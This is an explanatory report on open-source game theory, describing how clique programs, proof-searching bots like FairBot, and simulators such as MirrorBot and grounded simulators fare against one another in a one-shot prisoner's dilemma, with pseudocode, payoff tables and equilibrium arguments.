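# What happens when clique programs, proof searchers and simulators play each other in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma

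## The game, the programs and what counts as an outcome

Open-source game theory studies games in which the players are computer programs that can read one another's source code. Its standard example is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where self-interest leads both players to defect even though both would do better by cooperating. Programs that read each other's code can avoid this result. Since the 1980s researchers have found several programs that cooperate with copies of themselves. Some compare the two programs' source code, some search for mathematical proofs about the opponent, and some run the opponent and copy its action. Programs of different kinds may not cooperate with each other, and it is often unclear from their code whether they will. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, suggest that such games could model AI agents,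 smart contracts and human institutions with transparent rules.

### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or to defect (D), and neither sees the other's choice before making their own. The payoffs, with the first player's number first, are the ones in Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
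|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First player defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Oesterheld described the same payoffs to Filan (2026) in another way. Each player can either take 1 or give the other player 3. If both give, each gets 3. If one takes while the other gives, the taker gets 1 + 3 = 4 and the giver gets nothing.

In this version, I receive whatever the other player sends regardless of what I do, so taking the 1 always leaves me exactly 1 better off (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. It gives each player 1, while mutual cooperation would give each 3. Because the players meet only once, neither can punish a defection in a later round.

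The argument compares my two actions while assuming that the other player's action stays fixed. This is the right comparison when neither player can observe anything about the other.

### The program game

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing C or D directly. Each program's only input is the other's source code, and its output is an action. The programs exchange no messages while they run. The notation *p*(*q*) denotes the action that program *p* outputs when its input is the code of *q*. If the first player submits *p* and the second submits *q*, the outcome is the pair (*p*(*q*), *q*(*p*)), and the payoffs come from the table above. Outcomes list the first-named program's action first, so (D,C) means that the first program defected and the second cooperated.

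A player who now swaps a cooperating program for a defecting one also changes the text that the opponent's program receives, which may change the opponent's action. The dominance argument fails because it holds that action fixed. It works again only if the opponent's program ignores its input, so two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium. More generally, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that any equilibrium of the original game can be reproduced by a pair of programs that ignore each other. Reading source code therefore adds new equilibria without removing mutual defection. A Nash equilibrium between submitted programs is usually called a program equilibrium, a term Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, some twenty years after the first work on the idea.

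The rules allow a program to use its opponent's code arbitrarily. For example, it may cooperate if the fifth character of that code is an "a". Oesterheld recalled to Filan that many entries in an early tournament checked whether the opponent's code contained a particular word. He thought the winner contained the right words and defected anyway. The programs discussed here use the opponent's code in less arbitrary ways.

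### Six programs

The two simplest ignore the opponent altogether:

- CooperateBot always outputs C.
- DefectBot always outputs D.

They serve mostly as test cases. In the pseudocode for the other four, `me` stands for the program's own source code and `run(p, q)` for the action that `p` outputs on input `q`.

```
Clique program (opponent):
    if opponent == me: return C
    return D
```

The clique program compares its opponent's source code with its own character by character, so even one extra space counts as a difference. It is the oldest of the cooperative programs and is also known in the literature as CliqueBot or Cooperate with Copies.

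```
FairBot (opponent), with proof budget k:
    for every text t of at most k symbols:
        if t is a valid proof that run(opponent, me) = C:
            return C
    return D
```

A proof here is a text in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it. The axioms are usually those of Peano Arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers. Statements about programs can be expressed in this theory because a program's text can be coded as a number, and each step of its execution as a calculation on such numbers. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) write the proof search as a brute-force search through all strings in alphabetical order. They call the program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot. The name FairBot comes from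 *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* by Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), who credit the central result about it to unpublished work by Vladimir Slepnev.

```
MirrorBot (opponent):
    return run(opponent, me)
```

MirrorBot simulates the opponent playing against MirrorBot, then copies the opponent's move. This is the most obvious way to reward cooperation, but MirrorBot has no way to stop early. If the opponent also begins by simulating its own opponent, each simulation starts another without end.

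```
Grounded simulator (opponent):
    with probability ε: return C
    return run(opponent, me)
```

The only difference is the extra line. With a small probability ε, say one in a hundred, the program cooperates without looking at the opponent, so a chain of nested simulations eventually ends. Oesterheld (2018) proposed the program in *Robust program equilibrium* and compared it to tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the opponent's last move. The program is usually called ε-grounded FairBot, which is a little confusing because, unlike the original FairBot, it doesn't search for proofs.

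### How a program contains its own source code

All four definitions use `me`, which looks suspicious because a program that quotes its own text seems to need to quote that quotation too, and so on without end.

The easy way out is to stipulate it away. Cooper and colleagues simply assume that every program has access to its own code, and Critch and colleagues attach a copy of the code to each program as a string. But the assumption is a convenience. A program can rebuild its own text from inside, and programmers call a program that does so a quine. Here is one in Python:

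```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template with a gap marked `%r`. The second line fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result, which is the same two lines. The template doesn't need to contain a full copy of the program, because the second line supplies the missing part when the program runs. A program can also store the finished text in a variable and use it, for instance by comparing it with the opponent's code, as long as the template includes the instructions for doing so.

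Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can use its own text in any computable task. Barasz and colleagues treat programs as formulas of arithmetic, so they use the corresponding tool for formulas, the diagonal lemma. FairBot's self-reference is therefore not a problem in itself. It is harder to work out what FairBot does when the opponent's behaviour in turn depends on FairBot.

### Soundness, and why no program exploits FairBot

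A proof system is sound if everything it proves is true. Peano Arithmetic is sound because its axioms are true of the ordinary whole numbers and its rules of inference lead from truths only to truths. Duclaux and colleagues add one axiom to name the two actions. They prove their system sound in the same way and have checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

FairBot returns C only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. Since the proof system is sound, any opponent FairBot cooperates with also cooperates, so the outcome (C,D) cannot occur.

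Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates while its opponent defects. The argument that FairBot is unexploitable applies to every proof budget and every opponent, including one that is longer, more sophisticated or written specifically to fool FairBot. For example, FairBot defects against DefectBot whatever the value of *k*, because "DefectBot cooperates" is false and therefore has no proof of any length.

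Soundness rules out proofs of false statements, but a true statement may still have no proof that fits the budget. FairBot with a budget of ten symbols defects against CooperateBot, because ten symbols are too few to write down the statement it must prove. Critch and colleagues make the same point with a program that looks for proofs of defection. Ten characters are too few for a proof that DefectBot defects, while a billion, about 200,000 pages, are ample. Duclaux and colleagues prove that FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot at every sufficiently large budget, but do not calculate how large the budget must be.

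FairBot defects unless it proves that its opponent cooperates, so its defection doesn't imply that it has proved the opponent will defect. It can end up at (D,C), scoring 4 against a program that cooperates, because it failed to prove that cooperation. Soundness alone doesn't determine how two FairBots play each other, since it is consistent with both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Showing that they cooperate requires Löb's theorem, a result in logic about statements that follow from their own provability.

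The clique program is unexploitable, since it cooperates only with an exact copy, which makes the same comparison and cooperates too. The grounded simulator is not strictly unexploitable, because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. MirrorBot is unexploitable by any opponent that uses no random numbers, because the run it copies and the opponent's real run are the same computation. If the opponent tosses a fair coin, the simulated toss and the real one can differ, and a quarter of the time MirrorBot cooperates while the opponent defects. The results for the grounded simulator and MirrorBot follow directly from the definitions.

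### Choices that decide an outcome

Authors have given several answers to the question of what happens when MirrorBot plays MirrorBot. None of these answers is a mistake, because authors have set up the game differently and some pairings have no definite outcome until the setup is specified.

Barasz and colleagues put no limit on the length of proofs. Their FairBot cooperates if a proof exists, however long, and otherwise defects. This logical idealisation is useful because the outcome of a pairing then depends on which formulas are true, with no running time to consider. As real code, the program would list all possible texts in order of length and check each one. If a proof exists, FairBot eventually finds it and cooperates. If none exists, it searches for ever and never reaches the line that returns D. An unlimited FairBot running on a real machine would therefore output nothing against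 DefectBot. A better search method cannot fix this in general, because no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it has a proof. Oesterheld accordingly describes the unlimited version as "not actually a computer program in the usual sense".

With a budget *k*, FairBot has only finitely many texts to check, so in principle it always halts. But with an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are 50 to the power *k* texts of length *k* alone. Duclaux and colleagues regard the search as computationally impractical, and they find outcomes by proving theorems about the programs without running them. Critch and colleagues point out that the order of the search does not affect their results. A FairBot that happened to try the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. For the four programs here, a large budget gives the same outcomes as the idealisation, though not for every pairing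 of proof searchers.

The other main disagreement is over programs that do not halt. Oesterheld's setup can either guarantee that all programs halt or assign a default action, such as D, to those that do not. Cooper and colleagues leave the outcome undefined. Duclaux and colleagues admit only sets of programs in which every member halts against every other, so MirrorBot is not one of their players and appears only as a test that another program runs. In a tournament that Filan entered, the organisers disqualified any program that ran for too long.

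Two MirrorBots therefore defect against each other under one convention, score nothing under another, and cannot play each other at all under a third. Keeping "never halts" as a separate outcome seems most informative, since anyone who prefers a default action can substitute it afterwards. But a default applies only to the program a player submitted, not to simulations inside it, so a simulator that waits for an endless run never finishes either.

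The grounded simulator needs random numbers. Tennenholtz let programs randomise while they run, whereas Adam Kalai and colleagues, in a 2010 paper on commitments, kept the programs deterministic and let the players randomise over which one to submit. Cooper and colleagues keep every program deterministic but give it a random sequence as an additional input. Oesterheld does the same with random bits. If ε is 1/128, for example, the grounded simulator reads seven bits and cooperates immediately if all seven are zero. The bits are not part of the source code, so two copies of a program still have identical code when their bits differ. In this report, each player's program receives its own independent random sequence.

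When programs randomise, an outcome is a probability distribution over pairs of moves, and (C,C) means mutual cooperation with probability 1. Before cooperating, FairBot must prove that the opponent cooperates for every sequence of random bits the opponent might receive. The same soundness argument then applies, so FairBot remains unexploitable against opponents that randomise.

### The four programs against each other

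The table below assumes that the two clique programs are exact copies, that FairBot's budget is large and that ε is small but above zero. Oesterheld gives the results for two FairBots, for FairBot against the grounded simulator, and for two grounded simulators. The last result also holds if one of the two simulators has ε = 0, which makes it a MirrorBot. The paper doesn't give a result for FairBot against MirrorBot, but the argument for FairBot against the grounded simulator also works when ε is zero. MirrorBot's failure to halt against itself and the clique program's results against the other three programs follow from the programs' definitions. Oesterheld writes in summary that the other programs defect against the clique program, which leaves out the grounded simulator's occasional cooperation.

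| | Clique program | FairBot | MirrorBot | Grounded simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clique program | (C,C) | (D,D) | (D,D) | (D,D) with probability 1 − ε, (D,C) with probability ε |
| FairBot | (D,D) | (C,C) | (C,C) | (C,C) |
| MirrorBot | (D,D) | (C,C) | never halts | (C,C) |
| Grounded simulator | (D,D) with probability 1 − ε, (C,D) with probability ε | (C,C) | (C,C) | (C,C) |

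## Pairings with a clique program

A clique program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so its results are the easiest to work out. Preston McAfee described such a program in an unpublished 1984 paper. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, found the idea independently and learned of McAfee's paper just before the article went to print. Oesterheld also credits Ariel Rubinstein, who presented the program again in 1998. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, made it the founding example of program equilibrium.

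Comparing texts avoids the endless simulation that Howard foresaw if two programs tried to run each other. Howard's article includes a working BASIC version, made up of eighteen lines of instructions, the same eighteen lines stored as data, and a final END. The program reads the opponent's text line by line and checks it against the stored lines, once for the instructions and once for the data. Howard called the strategy MIRROR, but it is unrelated to MirrorBot, which runs its opponent.

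To show the advantage, Howard imagined a tournament between five copies of this program and five copies of DefectBot, in which everyone plays everyone else once. Mutual cooperation pays 2 in Howard's version of the game and mutual defection pays 1. Each DefectBot gets 1 from each of its nine matches, for a total of 9. Each clique program gets 2 from each of the other four copies and 1 from each of the five DefectBots, for a total of 13. With a payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation, as in the table at the start, the totals are 9 and 17.

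### Why two copies form an equilibrium

Suppose both players have submitted the same clique program, so each gets 3. If one player switches to any other text, the opponent's comparison fails and the opponent's program defects. The player who switched then gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating, both worse than 3. This is Tennenholtz's proof, and it needs no assumption about what the new program does. Switching can't earn the payoff of 4 that makes defection tempting in the ordinary game, because a clique program cooperates only with a copy of itself, and that copy also cooperates.

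### Clique programs by different authors

The equilibrium requires both players to submit the same text, which is unlikely unless they have agreed on it beforehand. Howard points out that anyone can make a new clique program by inserting a few spaces into the BASIC version and changing the stored copy to match. The new program recognises its own copies just as reliably, but it and the original defect against each other. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues) notes that even the first two clique programs would have failed to cooperate, since Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory.

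Clique programs can differ in ways less visible than the choice of programming language. When programs are formulas of arithmetic, each author needs a coding scheme, a rule for turning texts into numbers. Barasz and colleagues note that two clique programs with different coding schemes defect against each other, even if their authors had exactly the same idea.

No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike, so van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, reject comparing programs by their behaviour instead of their source code. Howard suggests comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for the prisoner's dilemma, so that programs sharing that subroutine could cooperate even if the rest of their code differed. But the comparison must establish that the opponent uses the subroutine to choose its move, because otherwise an opponent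 could include it, never run it, and defect.

### The rest of the row

The table lists the clique program's action and payoff first. Oesterheld states that the clique program defects against FairBot, CIMCIC and PrudentBot, and that each of them defects against it. The results for MirrorBot, CUPOD and the probe simulator follow from the programs' definitions.

| Opponent | Outcome | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
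| Exact copy | (C,C) | 3, 3 |
| Clique program with a different text | (D,D) | 1, 1 |
| CooperateBot | (D,C) | 4, 0 |
| DefectBot | (D,D) | 1, 1 |
| FairBot | (D,D) | 1, 1 |
| PrudentBot | (D,D) | 1, 1 |
| CIMCIC | (D,D) | 1, 1 |
| CUPOD with a large budget | (D,D) | 1, 1 |
| MirrorBot | (D,D) | 1, 1 |
| Grounded simulator with ε = 0.1 | (D,D) with probability 0.9, (D,C) with probability 0.1 | 1.3, 0.9 on average |
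| Probe simulator that copies the opponent's move against CooperateBot | (D,D) | 1, 1 |

FairBot defects against the clique program, as it does against DefectBot, because it needs to prove that its opponent cooperates with it, which is false. PrudentBot is a FairBot that also needs a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. The clique program does defect against DefectBot, but PrudentBot still defects because the clique program doesn't cooperate with it.

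CIMCIC, a proof searcher that cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies the opponent's, also defects here, but for a different reason. If it found a proof, it would cooperate while the clique program defected. The implication would then be false, and a sound system cannot prove a false statement. So CIMCIC finds no proof and defects. Its defection makes the implication true, because an implication counts as true in logic whenever its "if" part is false. The implication is therefore true but has no proof within CIMCIC's budget. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem relies on a similar sentence, one that is true exactly if it has no proof.

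CUPOD reverses FairBot's rule and cooperates unless it proves that the opponent defects. Against a clique program, it only has to prove that the two programs' texts differ. The budget *k* appears in CUPOD's text only as a written number, so the text grows very slowly as *k* increases, and a large budget is more than enough for the proof. If the budget is too small, CUPOD fails to find the proof, cooperates and gets 0.

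MirrorBot runs the clique program on MirrorBot's text. The clique program finds that this text differs from its own and returns D without running any other program, so the simulation halts and MirrorBot copies the defection. A probe simulator runs its opponent against fixed simple programs and not against itself. The one in the table finds that the clique program defects against CooperateBot, so it defects too. A probe simulator that required only that its opponent defect against DefectBot would cooperate with the clique program and get 0.

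The grounded simulator still cooperates with probability ε, so its average payoff is 1 − ε. The clique program gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + 3ε. At ε = 0.1, the simulator averages 0.9 and the clique program averages 1.3. Compared with mutual defection, the simulator loses ε on average and the clique program gains 3ε.

None of these opponents could have scored more than 1 against a clique program. A clique program returns D on every text except its own, so to everyone outside the clique it is equivalent to DefectBot. A longer proof search or a cleverer simulation may change the outsider's move but not the clique program's, and the outsider's best move is always to defect. Mutual defection is therefore the best result FairBot could get, and only a change to the clique program could turn that cell into (C,C).

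### Lists of approved programs

A clique program can be extended with a list of other texts with which it also cooperates. Barasz and colleagues warn that the author must list only programs that will cooperate with the new version. Suppose Alice submits an ordinary clique program, and Bob writes one that cooperates with its own copies and with Alice's exact text. Bob's program cooperates because Alice's text is on its list, but Alice's program defects because Bob's text differs from its own. Bob gets 0 and Alice gets 4, although Alice did nothing to exploit the list and may not know it exists.

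Nakayama, in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, proves that every clique program has a counterpart that it exploits. The counterpart cooperates with the clique program's text and defects against everything else, including copies of itself. The two programs give the same output on every input, but when they meet, the clique program defects and gets 4, while the counterpart cooperates and gets 0.

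A one-sided list is safe when the program on it rewards cooperation. If Bob lists the exact text of a FairBot with a large budget instead of Alice's text, that FairBot can prove that Bob's program cooperates with it, and both players get 3. In a similar case that Howard describes, a program on a fast computer forecasts what each slower program will do against it and copies that move. The people who wrote the slower programs have its listing, so their programs store it and cooperate whenever they meet it. These programs still defect against slower programs of other types, so the fast program does best of all. Each entry on a list covers only one text, however, so a FairBot with a budget one symbol larger would be missing from Bob's list, and Bob's program would defect against it.

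Two clique programs can cooperate only if each lists the other, but if Alice and Bob each write one, they can't do this by pasting in each other's full code. Alice's program would contain all of Bob's plus some instructions of its own, so it would have to be longer than Bob's. Bob's would have to be longer than Alice's for the same reason, which is impossible.

As with a program's own text, the solution is to rebuild the other program's text at run time. *Loebian cooperation version 2*, a draft posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that Kleene's recursion theorem covers programs that refer to each other as well as programs that refer to themselves. Here is a small example in Python:

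```
s = 's = %r\nn = %d\nprint(s %% (s, 3 - n))'
n = 1
print(s % (s, 3 - n))
```

This program prints a second program, identical except that its middle line reads `n = 2`, and the second program prints the first. Each can therefore build the other's full text from a shared template and a number, and could compare that text with its opponent's code instead of printing it. Howard mentions that the same technique gives two programs that cooperate with each other but not with copies of themselves.

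Alice and Bob can use the technique only if they agree on the template before either has finished writing. LaVictoire and colleagues object to approved lists because the programmers of any two cooperating programs must still anticipate each other. If Alice later corrects a spelling mistake in a comment, Bob's program will no longer recognise hers.

A clique program can cover more texts with a rule than with a list. For instance, it could delete all comments and unnecessary spaces from both texts before comparing them, so that programs differing only in those details would cooperate. Nakayama generalises this by counting programs as kin if they descend from a common ancestor, for example through the addition of redundant instructions. An algorithm can check this relation, and a family may contain infinitely many programs that cooperate with one another. Programs from different families still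 defect against each other. Nakayama also considers a rule that would admit every program of this kind, whatever its family, but Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can tell whether a program computes a function of a given kind, unless every program does or none does.

### JustBot

Text comparison can also defeat a proof searcher that looks for the wrong proof. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which cooperates if it proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot looks for a proof of the same statement, so the two programs give the same output against every opponent. For instance, both defect against an ordinary clique program.

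Suppose a program cooperates with FairBot's exact text and defects against everything else. FairBot proves that the program will cooperate with it and cooperates too, so both get 3. When the same program meets JustBot, JustBot finds the same proof and cooperates. But JustBot's text is not FairBot's text, so the program defects and gets 4, while JustBot gets 0.

JustBot correctly proved how the opponent would treat FairBot, but the opponent was playing JustBot. FairBot is safe because it requires a proof about its own match. Barasz and colleagues show that an opponent cannot exploit JustBot if the opponent's action depends only on what it can prove about other programs' behaviour, because it must then treat JustBot and FairBot alike. An opponent can tell them apart only by using some other feature of their code, such as its exact wording.

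### The case for clique programs

Van der Hoek and colleagues list simplicity among the advantages of comparing texts. A clique program reads through the two texts at most once, whereas FairBot's brute-force search takes impractically long. A clique program is also easy to understand, since anyone who can see whether two files are identical can predict what it will do.

A clique program can't be exploited as long as it compares two strings correctly, whereas FairBot needs a sound proof system and a proof checker without mistakes. The clique program also gets 4 against CooperateBot, while FairBot gets 3. LaVictoire and colleagues regard FairBot's cooperation there as a flaw, because CooperateBot would have cooperated anyway.

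The method also extends beyond the prisoner's dilemma. In Tennenholtz's general version, all the players submit the same text, which contains instructions for each of them. If the texts match, the players carry out the agreed strategies. If one player's text differs, the others play strategies that keep that player's payoff as low as possible. Tennenholtz proves that this can sustain any combination of strategies, including randomised ones, that gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold them to. Oesterheld noted in 2022 that the proof searchers and the grounded simulator were not enough to prove the same result for games with any number of players.

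## Simulators against simulators

A simulator responds to its opponent's action, so the extra spaces that make a clique program defect don't affect it. Two people can therefore write cooperating simulators without agreeing on a text beforehand, as long as the simulations end.

### Why two MirrorBots never finish

Suppose Alice and Bob both submit MirrorBot, which copies its opponent's simulated move. When Alice's program starts, it sets off these calls:

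1. Alice's program receives Bob's code and runs Bob's program on Alice's code.
2. Bob's program receives Alice's code and runs Alice's program on Bob's code.
3. Alice's program receives Bob's code and runs Bob's program on Alice's code.

Call 3 runs the same program on the same input as call 1, so it leads to another copy of call 2, and so on. Each call waits for the next one to return an action, and none ever does. A real computer has to store every unfinished call, so it would eventually run out of memory. Bob's program gets stuck in the same way.

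A cleverer MirrorBot might detect that call 3 repeats call 1, but this wouldn't determine which action it should return. Let *x* be the probability that Alice's program cooperates and *y* the probability that Bob's does. Because each program copies the other, the only requirement is that *x* = *y*, which is satisfied by mutual cooperation, mutual defection and any equal probabilities in between. Filan suggests that a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that can predict even programs that consult it, could determine which probability the programs use, though the answer would depend on the oracle.

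The trouble arises only because both programs simulate. If Bob could see Alice's MirrorBot before choosing his own program, he would do best to submit one that always cooperates. MirrorBot would run that program once, copy its C and stop.

### How grounding ends the chain

Now suppose Alice and Bob both submit grounded simulators. Each call draws a random number between 0 and 1 and cooperates outright if it is below ε. With ε = 0.1, a run of Alice's program might go like this:

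```
Alice's program draws 0.62 and runs Bob's program
    Bob's program draws 0.35 and runs Alice's program
        Alice's program draws 0.04 and returns C
    Bob's program copies C
Alice's program copies C
```

The innermost call returns C unconditionally, and every caller copies the action it receives, so the outermost call also returns C, however long the chain is. Bob's program runs a separate chain with its own random numbers. That chain may have a different length, but it also returns C, so the outcome is (C,C) with probability 1.

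Each call ends the chain with probability ε, so a chain contains 1/ε calls on average, counting the first. When ε = 0.1, the average is 10 calls, about half of all chains end within seven, and about 0.5% (0.9^50) run past 50. An endless chain is possible in principle but has probability zero.

For the two probabilities *x* and *y*, grounding replaces *x* = *y* with the equations *x* = ε + (1 − ε)*y* and *y* = ε + (1 − ε)*x*. Their only solution is *x* = *y* = 1.

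The outcome also depends on which action the first line specifies. If both programs defected outright with probability ε, every chain of simulations would end in D and every caller would copy it, so the outcome would be (D,D). If instead Alice's program cooperated outright with probability 0.1 and Bob's defected outright with the same probability, Alice's program would cooperate about 53% of the time and Bob's about 47%.

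### One grounded side is enough

If Alice submits MirrorBot and Bob submits a grounded simulator, every second call in the chain has a chance of stopping. The first call that stops returns C, and all the others copy it. MirrorBot therefore halts and cooperates, although it cannot stop the chain itself. At ε = 0.1, the chain contains 20 calls on average if it starts with MirrorBot and 19 if it starts with the grounded simulator.

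The same reasoning applies when both programs are grounded but use different values of ε, so their programmers don't have to agree on a value.

The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes using a time limit instead. Its BudgetBot is a MirrorBot that allows its simulation one second and defects if the time runs out. By this definition, two BudgetBots defect against each other, because the outermost simulation starts first and so reaches its limit first. BudgetBot may also run out of time against a grounded simulator if the chain is long or the computer is slow.

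If BudgetBot cooperated when time ran out, two copies would reach (C,C) instead. But an opponent could then exploit it by waiting two seconds and defecting. Grounding avoids this weakness because the opponent's program can't influence the random draw that decides whether the grounded simulator cooperates outright.

### The equilibrium condition

Two grounded simulators are in equilibrium only if neither player would gain by switching programs. If Bob keeps his simulator and Alice switches to DefectBot, she averages 1 + 3ε, the same as a clique program gets against a grounded simulator. She got 3 before switching, so she gains nothing if ε is at most 2/3.

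Alice could also choose a program that defects only some of the time. If it cooperates with Bob's program with probability *p*, Bob's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*. Alice receives 3 whenever Bob's program cooperates and another 1 whenever her own defects, so her average payoff is

3(ε + (1 − ε)*p*) + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*p*.

When ε is below 2/3, Alice's expected payoff rises with *p* and reaches its maximum of 3 at *p* = 1. No halting program can do better, however it chooses its action. When ε is exactly 2/3, Alice gets 3 whatever she does. Above 2/3, Bob's program cooperates outright so often that DefectBot is the best reply.

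Oesterheld states the result for two simulators whose values of ε may differ. They cooperate and form an equilibrium if both values are at most 2/3 and at least one is above zero.

The choice of ε trades losses against running time. Halving ε halves the grounded simulator's average loss to DefectBot but doubles the average length of the chain against another grounded simulator. With ε = 0.01, the program loses 0.01 on average to DefectBot and needs an average of 100 calls to cooperate with its copy.

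Filan objected that this is wasteful, because the two programs only pass the same action back and forth. By contrast, FairBot's proof of cooperation with its copy doesn't get longer as ε shrinks. Oesterheld agreed, and suggested that a compiler could recognise the pattern, pick the length of the chain at random and skip the calls. Since every chain between these two programs ends in C, it could even return C immediately.

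### The link to tit for tat

The chain resembles a repeated game when read from the inside out. The innermost call plays the first round and cooperates without having seen any earlier move. The call around it plays the second round by copying the other program's previous move, and the outermost call makes the only move that counts. In his original paper, Oesterheld used this correspondence to turn other strategies for repeated games into programs for a one-shot game.

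The correspondence also holds for payoffs. In a repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε, tit for tat cooperates in the first round against an opponent that always defects, then defects in every later round. The first round makes up a share ε of the expected number of rounds, so tit for tat averages 1 − ε per round and its opponent averages 1 + 3ε. The grounded simulator and DefectBot have the same expected payoffs in a single game.

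Oesterheld's method covers only strategies that depend solely on the opponent's last move. It excludes win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats the player's last action if the opponent cooperated and switches otherwise, because that strategy also depends on the player's own last move. It also excludes grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent first defects and defects from then on.

### Simulators with longer memories

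A program that bases its move on both players' previous moves has to run two simulations, and each of those may start two more. With ε = 0.1, each call leads to 1.8 further calls on average, so the calls multiply faster than they end. Cooper and colleagues show that the probability of halting is then at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 11%. A game with three players causes the same problem if each program simulates both of its opponents.

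One solution is to control the random numbers that the simulated programs receive. Suppose a program's random sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04 and ε is 0.1. The first number below 0.1 is in third place, so the program treats this as the third round of an imaginary repeated game. To find out what happened in the first round, it runs all the players' programs, including its own, on the sequence starting at 0.04. For the second round, it runs them on the sequence starting at 0.35. Programs built this way all stop at the same number, so the simulations don't branch endlessly. They can use strategies that depend on the whole history, including grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift.

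The method still repeats a great deal of work because different branches run the same program on the same sequence. For small ε, the average running time is infinite, even though each run ends with probability 1. If the program stores each result and reuses it, the average becomes finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε.

The programs also halt when their values of ε differ, and against some programs of other designs. Roughly, the other program must not run itself directly, must start only finitely many simulations, and must pass on its random sequence with at most a fixed number of entries removed. A grounded simulator that uses one entry and passes on the rest meets these conditions. It follows from the definitions that this simulator cooperates with a grim-trigger program of the new kind, because every move in the imaginary history is C.

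### Shared and private random numbers

Cooper and colleagues consider two versions of the game. In one, all the programs receive a common random sequence in addition to their private ones, so the simulated history is the same for everyone. The programs can then sustain any average payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their moves, as long as each player gets more than the others could limit them to. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player must get more than 1.

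In this version, a program could hide a defection behind a private coin toss, so the strategies in the proof punish any use of private random numbers. They would also punish an ordinary grounded simulator that drew its ε from its private sequence, and cooperation could then fail. To avoid this, the simulator would have to draw ε from the common sequence.

In the other version, each program has only its own random sequence, so Bob's program may act differently in Alice's simulation than it does in the actual game. In one example, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects while the others cooperate gets 14. The other two can reduce this to 9, but only if both hire a lawyer. Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, depending on its private random numbers. The other programs simulate it with different numbers, so each detects the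 defection independently and the two often fail to act together. The first pirate averages more than 10.6 gold pieces whatever punishment the others use. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, a broad class of simulation-based programs cannot sustain full cooperation in this game.

The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0 avoids this difficulty, because each player's payoff is the sum of a part that depends only on their own action and a part that depends only on the other player's. Cooper and colleagues prove that in such games, private random numbers are enough to sustain any payoffs that independent strategies can produce, provided each player gets more than the punishment payoff.

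For example, Alice's program could cooperate 60% of the time while Bob's always cooperates. Alice would get 3 + 0.4 = 3.4 on average and Bob would get 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Alice's program can do this by cooperating in three of every five imaginary rounds. Bob's program can then allow defections that fit this pattern and treat any others as deviations.

### Probe simulators

Probe simulators avoid endless chains by testing the opponent against fixed programs. Duclaux and colleagues define four of them:

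```
TitForTatBot (opponent):
    return run(opponent, CooperateBot)

DBot (opponent):
    if run(opponent, DefectBot) == C: return D
    return C

OBot (opponent):
    if run(opponent, CooperateBot) == D: return D
    return run(opponent, DefectBot)

EBot (opponent):
    if run(opponent, DefectBot) == C: return D
    if run(opponent, CooperateBot) == C: return C
    return run(opponent, MirrorBot)
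```

TitForTatBot does whatever its opponent does against CooperateBot. DBot defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot, and cooperates otherwise. OBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. EBot, like DBot, defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise, it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with either CooperateBot or MirrorBot.

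How two of these programs play each other depends only on how each treats the three probes, CooperateBot, DefectBot and MirrorBot. The outcome matrix that Duclaux and colleagues proved in Lean gives the actions against CooperateBot and DefectBot, and the actions against MirrorBot follow from the definitions.

| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against MirrorBot |
|---|---|---|---|
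| TitForTatBot | C | D | C |
| EBot | D | D | C |
| DBot | D | C | C |
| OBot | C | D | D |

DBot cooperates with DefectBot because DefectBot defects against DefectBot, which passes DBot's test. This earns DBot a payoff of 0.

The next table comes from the same matrix. As before, the action of the program named on the left comes first.

| | OBot | TitForTatBot | EBot | DBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
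| OBot | (D,D) | (D,C) | (D,C) | (D,C) |
| TitForTatBot | (C,D) | (C,C) | (D,C) | (D,C) |
| EBot | (C,D) | (C,D) | (C,C) | (D,C) |
| DBot | (C,D) | (C,D) | (C,D) | (D,D) |

TitForTatBot and EBot cooperate with their own copies. Whenever two different probe simulators meet, however, one exploits the other.

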